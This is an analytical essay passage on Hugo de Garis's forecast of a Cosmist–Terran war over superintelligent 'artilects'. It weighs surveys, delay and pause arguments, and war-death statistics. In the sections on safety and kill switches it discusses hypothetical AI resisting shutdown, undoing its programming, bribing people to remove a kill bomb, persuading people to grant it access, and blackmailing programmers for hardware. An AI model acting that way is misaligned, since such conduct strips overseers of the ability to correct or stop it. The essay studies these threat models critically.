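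De Garis believed that artilect builders would have to rely on evolutionary engineering, which he regarded as his own invention, and he felt partly responsible for the suffering he expected to follow. He could say in his defence that somebody else would soon have thought of evolving circuits in hardware, so he only brought the idea forward by a few years. The best excuse for his work is that it probably did little to bring artilects closer, because the leading AI systems came from gradient descent rather than evolutionary engineering. He could not have offered this excuse in 2001, when he expected his work to matter a great deal.

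His remaining reason, which he also gave Goertzel, was that it was too early to stop. This conflicts with his own forecast that the robot industry will become almost impossible to stop. If he was right about that, each successful product would make it harder for humanity to refuse later. Someone who really wanted to leave the choice open would have tried to set limits before the industry grew, or at least would not have helped it grow.

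The reason was also temporary, since de Garis wrote that humanity should be ready to decide once artificial brains "really do start becoming smart". Judging by how much AI impressed him in 2026, that time has come. He retired long ago and has no research left to stop, but anyone building such systems now would need a better argument than the one he gave in 2001.

A critic could also say that his warnings might start the war sooner by giving each side a reason to arm. De Garis concedes that this is possible, but replies that humanity would be more likely to survive a war among humans than an attempt by artilects to exterminate it. Here he argues as a Terran, because he puts human survival ahead of creating artilects.

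### If billions of deaths were certain

The question that tortures de Garis most is whether he would continue his research if he were certain it would eventually lead to billions of deaths. He says he would have to search his heart to see how attached he was to the Cosmist dream. His "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, reasoning that one species on a speck of a planet doesn't matter to the universe. But he is also human, and he finds the idea "totally repulsive". He concludes that he and everyone else will have to learn to live with the dilemma. Philosophers use "dilemma" more strictly, for cases in which a person ought to do each of two things but can't do both, and de Garis doesn't try to show that his is one of them.

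The question stipulates the facts, so de Garis can't be hesitating because he is unsure of them. He might be unsure which side of him is right, but someone who thinks there is a right answer and hasn't found it would normally look for more arguments. De Garis instead proposes to find out how attached he is to his dream. That wouldn't settle the matter, because people have done terrible things for dreams they were deeply attached to, and their attachment didn't justify what they did.

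It seems more likely that two of his values conflict. He cares about both the glory of artilects and human lives, and choosing either would feel to him like betraying the other. This explains why he finds the question painful, but not why he leaves it unanswered. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients also has to betray someone, but still has to decide who gets the dose.

His answer is also somewhat evasive. He remarks that certainty is "hypothetical anyway", but earlier in the draft he calls a major war over artilects "almost certain", expects it to kill billions, and thinks his own work is helping to cause it. The hypothetical case is therefore close to what he predicts. In practice he also had an answer, because in the chapter on the Cosmists he asks whether gigadeath would make him a worse monster than Hitler or Stalin, and then writes that he pushes on despite all this.

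De Garis denies being the kind of fanatic who could say "with equanimity" that he would sacrifice a billion people for one advanced artilect. This denial only rules out making the sacrifice calmly. Someone who made it in anguish would be more sympathetic, but a billion people would still die.

De Garis could have given a clearer answer by separating how good an outcome is from what he may do to bring it about. He could still think that a universe without artilects would be the greater tragedy, and also hold that nobody may build them if billions of people would die as a result. He would then be a Cosmist about what is valuable, but would stop his research if he knew it would lead to those deaths. This position would fit most of what he writes about his feelings, but not what he did.

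### The votes after his talks

De Garis usually ends his talks with a yes-or-no vote. In the 2008 paper, he says he asks people whether they personally feel that humanity should build "godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe humanity out.

De Garis had expected about 10% to vote with the Cosmists, because he assumed that hardly anyone would risk their family for something so abstract. The first vote was about even, and he reports that later ones ranged from 40/60 to 60/40.

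De Garis wondered at first whether people were voting at random because the ideas were new to them. He rewrote his talks to describe gigadeath more vividly and strengthen the Terran arguments, but the votes stayed near the middle. He gradually came to think that the issue "divides people within themselves". Listeners told him they felt the same conflict he did, and only a minority were clearly in one camp. A few were certain enough to tell him that he deserved to be killed if he persisted. He replied that they were among the first Terrans.

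Rewriting the talks was a good idea, but the result doesn't rule out random voting. If people had been weighing the arguments, a more frightening talk should have won the Terrans at least a few extra votes. De Garis found that the content of the talk made no difference, as would be expected if people were choosing at random.

The range of results could be due to chance as well. If $n$ people each toss a coin to decide their vote, then about 95% of the time the Cosmist share will be within

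$$\frac{98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

percentage points of 50%. For an audience of 100, that is from about 40% to about 60%, which is the whole range de Garis reports. In an audience of 1,000, chance would rarely produce anything outside 47% to 53%, so a 60/40 vote would mean that many people really did lean one way. He gives neither the size of his audiences nor the number of votes he took.

Random voting might still be a sign of inner conflict, since people equally drawn to both sides might choose at random, but so might people with no opinion. The American political scientist Philip Converse studied this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same people over four years. On some issues, so many of them switched back and forth that he concluded most had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random. De Garis's conversations after his talks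 are better evidence of inner conflict than the votes, though people who stay to speak to a lecturer probably care more than those who go home.

A vote can also be fairly even when the people who have made up their minds are split very unevenly. Suppose 80% of an audience is torn and divides equally, while the other 20% divides 10/90, as de Garis first expected. The Cosmists get $40 + 2 = 42\%$ of the vote and the Terrans get $40 + 18 = 58\%$. That is within his range, so his original guess could have been right about the people who had made up their minds.

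His audiences were not a fair sample of humanity either, since they had come to hear a brain builder talk about his work. De Garis guesses that more intelligent and better educated people will be more open to Cosmism. If so, his listeners were probably more Cosmist than the public. The Pew Research Center reported a similar gap in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of about 1,000 experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of about 5,400 American adults.

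The question refers to a risk of extinction without saying how large it is. Two people who agree about how much risk is acceptable might therefore vote differently, one voting yes because they imagine one chance in a billion and the other voting no because they imagine one chance in two. In the 2001 draft, de Garis describes simply asking people whether they were Cosmist or Terran, and he admits he chose those labels to favour the Cosmists. The 2008 wording leaves out whether anyone would fight over the answer.

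De Garis nonetheless concludes in the 2008 paper that such an even split will make the war more bitter. That would be plausible if half of humanity were firmly on each side. But if he is right that most people are divided within themselves, the votes are more reassuring than he thinks, because people who find the other side's case partly convincing are harder to recruit for a massacre.

De Garis doesn't expect the even split to last. In the 2001 draft, he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans when the decision is close, because humans evolved to pay attention to fear. Yet he dismisses the idea that the Terrans might win quickly and easily as a huge majority, partly because he expects the two sides to recognise the problem in "roughly equal numbers". The two predictions are compatible if the camps start out equal and fear then wins people over to the Terrans. But in that case,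 a vote in a lecture hall decades before anyone has seen a frightening machine is a poor guide to how people will divide when the decision is close.

### Surveys of the public

Surveys with better samples have found more support for the Terrans than de Garis did. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, reports on surveys of a total of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. But 38% thought that sentient AI should have legal rights if it existed. The last two answers are consistent, because a person can oppose creating a being and still think that others must treat it decently once it exists. People could not express this view in answer to de Garis's yes-or-no question.

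The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute has an interest in this result, and a neutral pollster might have worded the questions differently, but the finding is consistent with the earlier survey.

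The 64% are not all Terrans, though. Some would accept superhuman AI after a proof of safety, while de Garis's Terrans would never accept it. De Garis would tell them that no such proof is possible, and if he persuaded them, they might well join the Terrans. The 5% are not necessarily Cosmists either. Some may think that AI is harmless or that regulation doesn't work, and a person who sees no danger isn't accepting a risk of extinction for the sake of a god. Researchers who wanted to count Cosmists would have to state the risk and ask people whether the machine's existence was worth it.

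### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

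Many of these researchers were also divided within themselves. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. They were unsure what would happen, whereas de Garis remains torn even when he imagines knowing the outcome. Better evidence about safety could settle their doubts, but it would resolve his conflict only if it showed that nobody had to die.

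The survey also shows that researchers can see a serious chance of extinction and stay in the field, as de Garis did. These researchers aren't necessarily Cosmists. They might expect AI to cure diseases, think somebody else would build it anyway, or hope to make it safer from the inside. Those reasons are about benefits and dangers to people, and someone could accept them without caring whether the universe contained gods.

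### What people think is bad about extinction

In *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues studied some of the values behind the dispute in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People generally thought that creating a new happy person was good, not merely neutral, which gives the Cosmists some support against the procreation asymmetry. But the participants were judging the creation of human beings, which did not involve risking extinction.

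In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States how bad human extinction would be. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. They then asked whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Parfit would have chosen the last two, but in the basic version only 23% of participants did.

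The participants seem to have been thinking mainly about the people who would die. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half thought that the step from 80% to everyone was the worse one. About three-quarters thought so when the researchers said that humanity would otherwise go on to a far better future. A Terran could therefore win people over by describing what our descendants might achieve. A Cosmist might try the same with artilects, but the experiment described a better future for humanity.

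The middle outcome, in which 80 percent of humanity dies, would kill more than six billion people, about as many as the artilect war that de Garis forecasts. Most participants in the basic version thought that going from peace to that outcome was worse than going from that outcome to extinction. On that view, a war that kills billions to prevent extinction would cause most of the harm it was meant to prevent.

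## Ways out proposed by those who reject the choice

Many of the people who wrote to de Garis refused to take a side. They thought humanity could build artilects and keep them harmless, stop just short of building them, or let the Cosmists build them somewhere else. He prints their letters in the 2001 draft and answers each one. He then considers eight ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe, none of which he finds very probable.

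### Whether there are only two options

The choice is binary in the sense that artilects will either exist someday or never exist. But nobody makes it all at once, because people who decline to build artilects leave the next generation free to decide again.

"Building artilects" also covers many options with different levels of risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that some people imagined building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks this is wrong because the risk depends on how people build the machines. He concedes that nobody can reduce it to zero, and any remaining risk would be enough for de Garis's Terrans to oppose building them. Everyone else would judge a one-in-a-million chance of extinction very differently from a 50% chance.

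By de Garis's figures, a hand-held artilect performs $10^{24}$ times as many operations as a human brain. That is about 80 doublings, and in principle humanity could stop after any of them. De Garis would say that it couldn't stop in practice, because a machine that reaches human intelligence "becomes a genius an hour later". If so, the usable stopping points are all below the human level. But he expects machines to take decades to reach that level, so even on his account people would have time to choose where to stop.

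*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveys the existing proposals and sorts them into actions by society, external constraints on a machine, and ways of designing a machine to be safe. It lists de Garis among those who would do nothing, under the heading "Let them kill us", because he suggested that human extinction might not matter on a cosmic scale. This is unfair to him, since he also sympathizes with the Terrans, whose position belongs with the proposals to give up the technology. But the survey helps correct his picture of the debate, because his two answers are only a small part of its long list.

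### Making artilects safe

Several correspondents suggested something like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In Asimov's stories, a robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with that first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. One correspondent proposed putting "respect for humanity" into the basic software of the earliest artilects, so that later generations would inherit it.

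De Garis replies that nobody could write such a rule into a brain that nobody designed. This is a valid objection to Asimov's laws, since even today's developers don't know how to write "do no harm" directly into a model and instead train it towards good behaviour. Most of Asimov's plots also depend on the laws going wrong. Mutations would threaten any safeguard in machines that keep evolving blindly, but an artilect could copy its software exactly, or test a changed version before running it.

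De Garis's last reply is that a clever enough artilect could undo its programming. It could, but it would need a reason to. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that intelligent machines would tend to protect their goals for the same reason. An artilect that cared about humanity would therefore guard that concern against tampering, including its own. But an artilect that didn't care about humanity would guard its goals just as carefully, so its builders might have only one chance to get them right.

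In 2001, the year of de Garis's draft, the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long attempt to work out how to build a friendly AI. De Garis gives no good reason to think this is impossible. But Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on building superintelligent AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Friendly design is a real third option, but nobody has yet shown how to do it, so for now it is mainly an argument for waiting until somebody has.

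Another correspondent advised de Garis to put a bomb in every machine. De Garis grants that this might work for a single isolated artilect. If the artilect were spread over a network, people would have to destroy the whole network. He thinks losing the internet and all the world's computers would leave millions of people out of work and probably starving. He also expects a clever artilect to resent living "under a guillotine" and to bribe someone to remove the bomb, perhaps with a cure for cancer.

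This reply is better than de Garis realised, because the artilect hardly needs the survival instinct he assumes it has. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, offers a partial answer. It shows that a machine can have an incentive to leave its switch alone if it is unsure what people want and treats their reaching for the switch as evidence that it is making a mistake. The incentive disappears once the machine is certain that it knows better. The reliability of a kill switch therefore depends on the machine's motives, and anyone who could guarantee those motives would have much less need of the switch.

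De Garis gives a similar answer to a programmer who wrote that machines can't fire missiles unless people let them. He argues that an artilect could bargain for access or persuade people to grant it, and that an artilect isolated enough to persuade nobody would be useless to them. The claim about usefulness is too strong, because a machine that only produced mathematical proofs, which a simple program then checked, could be very useful with hardly any human contact. But few Cosmists would be satisfied with a godlike machine confined to mathematics.

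The most trusting letter says that humans evolved past the apes without wanting to exterminate them, so artilects could live in harmony with us. De Garis replies that people butcher cows and pigs without much thought. He could have cited the apes themselves, since every other species of great ape is now endangered, mostly because people took over their forests for other uses.

### Stopping short of artilects

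The correspondent who proposed the mirror test also asked why people couldn't stop just short of artilects and build only machines they can control. De Garis responds by listing what the Cosmists would lose, such as a scientific religion and the chance to create the next dominant species. This explains why they would hate a cap on machine intelligence, but it isn't an argument that a cap would fail.

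He expects a cap to fail because enforcing it would take a police state. That is too pessimistic at present, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But if chips and algorithms kept improving under a cap, people might eventually be able to build forbidden machines on ordinary computers.

A permanent cap below the level of an artilect is exactly what the Terrans want, so it isn't a third option, but a cap that rises over time might be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that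 there are no limits. He has a point, because a limit that always rises in time for the next model would restrain nobody. Whether the proposed limits would restrain developers depends on who decides that the safeguards are sufficient, and on whether they can refuse to let a developer pass a threshold.

### The eight scenarios

De Garis asks whether humanity can avoid a catastrophe, and invites readers to write to him if they think of something better, since it might help him sleep.

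| Scenario | De Garis's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. The Terrans quickly kill all the Cosmists, only a few million people | The Cosmists will see the issue first and have time to prepare |
| 2. People get used to artilects, which ignore us and leave | Plausible, but Terran leaders won't accept the risk |
| 3. Cosmism becomes so unpopular that it dies out | A few hundred diehards would be enough to build artilects |
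| 4. Everybody becomes a Cyborg | Millions of people will refuse |
| 5. The Cosmists escape into space and die there | They will plan too well, though the Terrans will hunt them down |
| 6. The Cosmists escape and build artilects, which leave the solar system | Perhaps the likeliest, but the Terrans will catch them first |
| 7. The escaped Cosmists' artilects die out or kill one another | The Terrans won't gamble on it |
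| 8. Alien super-artilects destroy the Cosmists' artilects to save us | They would prefer the artilects to us |

It says something about the scale of his fears that the first scenario, a massacre of several million people, counts as a good outcome.

The reply to the third proposal is right that an idea with millions of passionate followers rarely disappears completely, and that a small group can keep working in secret. But a few hundred fugitives would be a matter for the police, and they could hardly fight one side of a world war.

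De Garis responds to the second and seventh scenarios by saying that the Terrans wouldn't accept the risk that the events might not happen. He doesn't really argue that the events won't happen. His response gives a reason to expect the Terrans to resist, but they might fail or notice too late, and then the artilects might leave peacefully.

Half of the proposals on the list depend on the Cosmists escaping Earth, which de Garis himself suggested in 1989. He now argues that billions of people on Earth would develop technology faster than a small colony and eventually build a missile fast enough to catch it. They might, but the missile would also have to arrive before the Cosmists finish the artilect. If the Cosmists leave at 1% of the speed of light and the Terrans take fifty years to develop a missile that flies twice as fast, the missile will need another fifty years to catch the ship. By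 then the Cosmists will have had a century to work and may have finished an artilect. Exile is therefore more likely to succeed than de Garis allows, at least for the Cosmists. It does little to protect everybody else, because the artilects could come back.

Judging the scenarios one at a time also makes the future look bleaker than it should. They mostly exclude one another, so their probabilities add up. If each of the eight had a 7% chance, each would be improbable, but humanity would still be more likely than not to escape the catastrophe de Garis predicts.

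The list of eight omits the outcomes that matter most, in which humanity agrees to wait, finds out how to build an artilect that people could trust, or closes the laboratories without killing anyone.

### Becoming the machines

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued for decades that people will merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that microscopic robots in the bloodstream would connect our brains to computers, and that nearly all of our thinking would eventually be artificial. Each step would resemble things that people already accept, such as implants that treat deafness or Parkinson's disease. Humans and machines would then be one species, leaving no separate species of machines to exterminate us. De Garis finds this the hardest of his scenarios to judge. He expects millions or even billions of people to try it as they see their friends benefit,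 and he thinks many would have their brains scanned into computers to become immortal. But he objects that millions of others would be repelled, that rich countries would change sooner than poor ones, and that living alongside Cyborgs would make the remaining humans more afraid.

He is surely right that people wouldn't all change at the same rate, but this alone shows only that some conflict would remain. The Amish have declined much of modern technology and live at peace with neighbours who use it. The comparison fails if the gap becomes very large. By de Garis's arithmetic, a Cyborg who kept adding to its brain would become practically indistinguishable from an artilect built from scratch, and people who stayed human would then face the danger that the Terrans feared from the start. Merging could be a way out if nearly everyone chose it or if the Cyborgs stopped at a modest level, but Kurzweil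 doesn't expect them to stop.

### The argument for delay

De Garis never properly considers waiting, although a century or two is nothing on his own cosmic scale.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* develops this thought into an argument, beginning with an estimate of the lives lost to delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about $10^{13}$ stars. If an advanced civilisation could draw $10^{42}$ operations a second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes $10^{17}$, the supercluster could support $10^{38}$ lives at a time. Every century of delay therefore forgoes about $10^{38}$ lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ a second. With only biological humans, ten billion to a star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second. A utilitarian might conclude that speed matters most.

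Bostrom still puts safety ahead of speed, because those resources will last for billions of years and a delay uses up only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose the future would last $T$ years and we have a probability $p$ of reaching it. Waiting $d$ years raises that probability by $\Delta$. Waiting is better if

$$(p+\Delta)(T-d) > pT, \quad \text{so} \quad d < \frac{\Delta\, T}{p+\Delta}$$

If $T$ is a billion years and $\Delta$ is one percentage point, the acceptable delay is at least $\Delta\, T$, which gives Bostrom's figure of ten million years. A delay of one century would be worthwhile if it improved the odds by as little as one in ten million.

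A Cosmist would have to change this argument slightly to adopt it. Bostrom worries about losing Earth-originating intelligent life or its potential, and artilects would be intelligent life from Earth. If they killed all humans and then flourished for a billion years, a Cosmist who cared only about artilects might count that as success. Such a Cosmist would not see making artilects safer for humans as a reason to wait.

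Even a Cosmist who doesn't care about human beings has reason to wait, because the project could fail. The first artilects might feel nothing, or suffer, or destroy one another, and if they had already wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to try again. Hurrying might also provoke the Terrans into a war that the Cosmists lost. If a century of research made either failure even slightly less likely, it would be worth the wait. Most Cosmists, including de Garis, also care about human beings, which gives them a further reason to wait. The argument for delay therefore works for nearly everyone who wants artilects for the sake of the very long future.

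### The people who die waiting

It works less well for someone who cares mainly about people now alive. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that such a person would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against that of dying of old age first. Bostrom (2026) works out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

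His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it works and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If it kills everybody with probability $x$, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 97\%$$

If the machine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

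Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the machine safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk, but about one person in forty dies. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and at 5% it is best not to wait. More elaborate versions assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In these versions, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", the best plan is often to pause at that point for some months or a few years.

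The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who was then 58 and worried that AI might kill him before he was 65, found this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery is too favorable. A patient decides for himself, whereas whoever launched a superintelligence would be deciding for billions of people, many of them young and healthy and some of them refusing. The model also assumes that the machine would cure our diseases. De Garis's artilects might take no more interest in them than we take in those of ants, and if they did nothing for us, the model would not justify any risk.

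Bostrom's model allows a possible compromise. He says that if less powerful AI sharply reduced deaths from ageing, it could make sense to wait much longer before building more powerful AI, perhaps fifty years, since most people would still be alive at the end. A Terran could support building machines to reduce those deaths, and a Cosmist's only loss would be the delay.

### A delay that never ends

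The Cosmists' best reply is that a delay might become permanent. For someone who cares about the long future, this matters far more than whether it lasts ten years or a thousand. Suppose building artilects now has an 80% chance of going well and waiting would raise that to 95%, but with probability $q$ the world never gets round to building them. Waiting is then better only if

$$(1-q) \times 0.95 > 0.80, \quad \text{so} \quad q < 16\%$$

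Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a "de facto permaban" without anyone deciding that it should. People might behave like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Or the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, because younger people with the same preference would replace them as they aged.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading developer slows down alone, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government can make it last longer, and a strictly enforced international ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue. This is a problem for both camps, because a pause strong enough to reassure the Terrans is also the kind most likely to last forever.

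Both outcomes have precedents. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and within about two years such experiments had resumed under safety rules. Many countries banned cloning human beings around the turn of the century, and those bans have lasted, with few people campaigning to lift them. Artilects would probably have more supporters than human cloning does. De Garis himself can't consistently worry much about a permanent ban, because he dismisses his third scenario on the ground that the Cosmists will never give up.

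A ban is less likely to become permanent if it states in advance what would end it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the call had more than 50,000 signatures. A Cosmist might fear that scientists would never reach a consensus, and a strict Terran would reject any condition for lifting the ban, but many people with views between these two could accept the proposal.

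### The middle course in politics

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories wanted to prepare the means of coordinating a slowdown later and were not yet asking for one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that they wanted a government involved because no company could risk slowing down alone.

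In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) described his company's strategy as a "middle way" between not building the technology and building it recklessly fast, and argued that the whole industry now had to slow down. In November he outlined legislation that, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. But he still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

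Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with his proposal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but thinks that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz's objection bears most directly on de Garis's dilemma, because if careful work can't make superintelligence safe, a wait of 90 days between models would only briefly postpone the choice.

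Even these modest measures were not law when VandeHei and Allen wrote in early December. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and their models were still becoming more powerful.

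## Whether the dispute would lead to a war that kills billions

De Garis expects every peaceful way out to fail, and he has twice described how the dispute would turn into a war. His account in the 2001 draft takes up most of a chapter. In the 2008 paper he reduces it to ten short steps and changes the ending.

### The steps to war

In the draft, the trouble starts as useful machines such as household robots and conversational computers improve every year, until people begin to ask "Just how smart will they let these machines get?" Governments set up advisory boards. Hostile groups sabotage the companies and kill some of their chiefs, and leading researchers get bodyguards. Most people still tolerate the machines as long as nobody gets hurt. Then something goes badly wrong. De Garis suggests that a household robot might poison its owners, or that a network of machines might blackmail its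 programmers for more hardware.

After one or more such disasters, the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on the robot industry resist at first, perhaps under an embargo, but nearly every government ends up adopting the ban. Committed Cosmists lose their jobs and live under surveillance. The richest and cleverest of them form a secret society and send several hundred people, disguised as miners or a religious order, to an asteroid to build artilects and weapons. When the Terrans find out, they threaten to destroy the colony, the colony threatens the earth, and eventually one side attacks.

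In the 2008 paper's list, the camps form political parties, and the Terrans seize the world government that de Garis expects to exist by mid-century. The Terrans then set out to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs, who expected the attack and have forces of their own. This list includes no ban or asteroid. Billions die in both versions, but in the draft a few hundred people have a weapon that could kill most of humanity, so the number of supporters in each camp hardly matters. The 2008 version requires a great many people to be willing to fight, because the war is between two mass movements.

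De Garis calls the asteroid story a sample and says that its details don't matter much, because many other scenarios would also end in gigadeath. He has a point, since the chances of different routes add up. But any one route is less likely than it seems while one is reading it. The asteroid story requires a ban, a secret colony, a weapon that could devastate the earth, discovery by the Terrans, an attack despite the colony's threat, and a reply that works. If each of these had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be

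$$0.8^6 \approx 26\%$$

Every route also requires at least one side that can kill billions of people and would rather do it than back down. De Garis compares the standoff to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which fits poorly with his prediction of a war because those two countries never fought one directly. He argues in the 2008 paper that people would feel more strongly about artilects, since earlier wars threatened only countries and this one would concern the whole species. But many people thought a nuclear war might end the species too, and that made them more careful. His standoff would be more dangerous in one respect, because Terrans who believed an artilect was nearly finished might think waiting was even worse than the colony's revenge.

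### A line through three wars

In the 2008 paper, de Garis takes the figure of billions from a graph of deaths in major wars. The graph shows one million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and continues upwards to billions late in this century. He regards this as the typical death toll of any major war at that time, whatever people are fighting about.

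The result depends heavily on the shape of the line. A straight line from the Napoleonic Wars through the Second World War gives only about 160 million deaths in 2090. To reach billions, one has to assume that the toll keeps multiplying at a steady rate. If the Second World War killed 75 million people, the toll rose 75-fold in the 133 years between the middle of the Napoleonic Wars and the middle of that war. Another 148 years of the same growth gives

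$$75 \text{ million} \times 75^{148/133} \approx 9 \text{ billion}$$

That would be nearly everyone, since the United Nations expects a population of about ten billion by then. Other pairs of de Garis's wars give very different answers:

| Wars used to draw the line | Deaths in a major war in 2090 |
|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars and First World War | 2.6 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars and Second World War | 9 billion |
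| First and Second World Wars | 140 billion |

The last figure is about fourteen times the expected population.

De Garis also chose wars that fit a rising trend. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, about as many as he gives for the First World War. A line from that rebellion through the Second World War reaches about 750 million deaths in 2090, less than one gigadeath. The deadliest wars since 1945 have killed a few million people each, but his growth rate would put the toll of a major war in 2000 at nearly 500 million. Excluding these later wars because they were not major would mean counting only the wars that fit his trend.

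His argument is stronger without the graph, because people already have weapons that might kill billions. In *Global Food Insecurity and Famine from Reduced Crop, Marine Fishery and Livestock Production* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight. Other scientists think less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how likely such a war is.

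### The statistics of very large wars

Researchers who estimate the likelihood use far more than three wars. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, analysed 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new one started every 1.91 years on average. He found that the sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, in which the chance that a war reaches at least $x$ battle deaths is proportional to $x^{-0.53}$. A war ten times as deadly is therefore only about 3.4 times rarer. Most wars are small and a few are gigantic, so it makes little sense to speak of a typical toll for a major war.

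If this pattern continues, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports Clauset's estimate that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of one in under 400 years. He told the magazine that nobody should treat such figures as predictions, because they assume that the pattern of the past two centuries never changes.

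These figures leave out civilians, who would probably make up most of the dead in an artilect war. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, more than four times its battle deaths. At the same ratio, a war with about 230 million battle deaths would kill a billion people. Clauset's power law implies a war that large about every 650 years, or roughly an 11% chance of one before 2100.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar result from different data. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each had more than 3,000 casualties, including civil wars and mass killings by dictators. In one version of the data, they scaled every toll to the world population of 2015. They then applied extreme value theory, which uses the largest recorded events to estimate how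 often even larger ones occur.

The average toll first came out as infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the death tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted their curve, and converted the results back. The average toll of a large conflict was then about twice the historical average, which suggests that humanity has been somewhat lucky so far. On their curve, about one in a hundred conflicts that kill at least half a million people, scaled to today's population, would kill a billion. Conflicts that kill at least half a million have happened about once a decade, so one that kills a billion should happen about once in a thousand years, which gives about a 7% chance before 2100.

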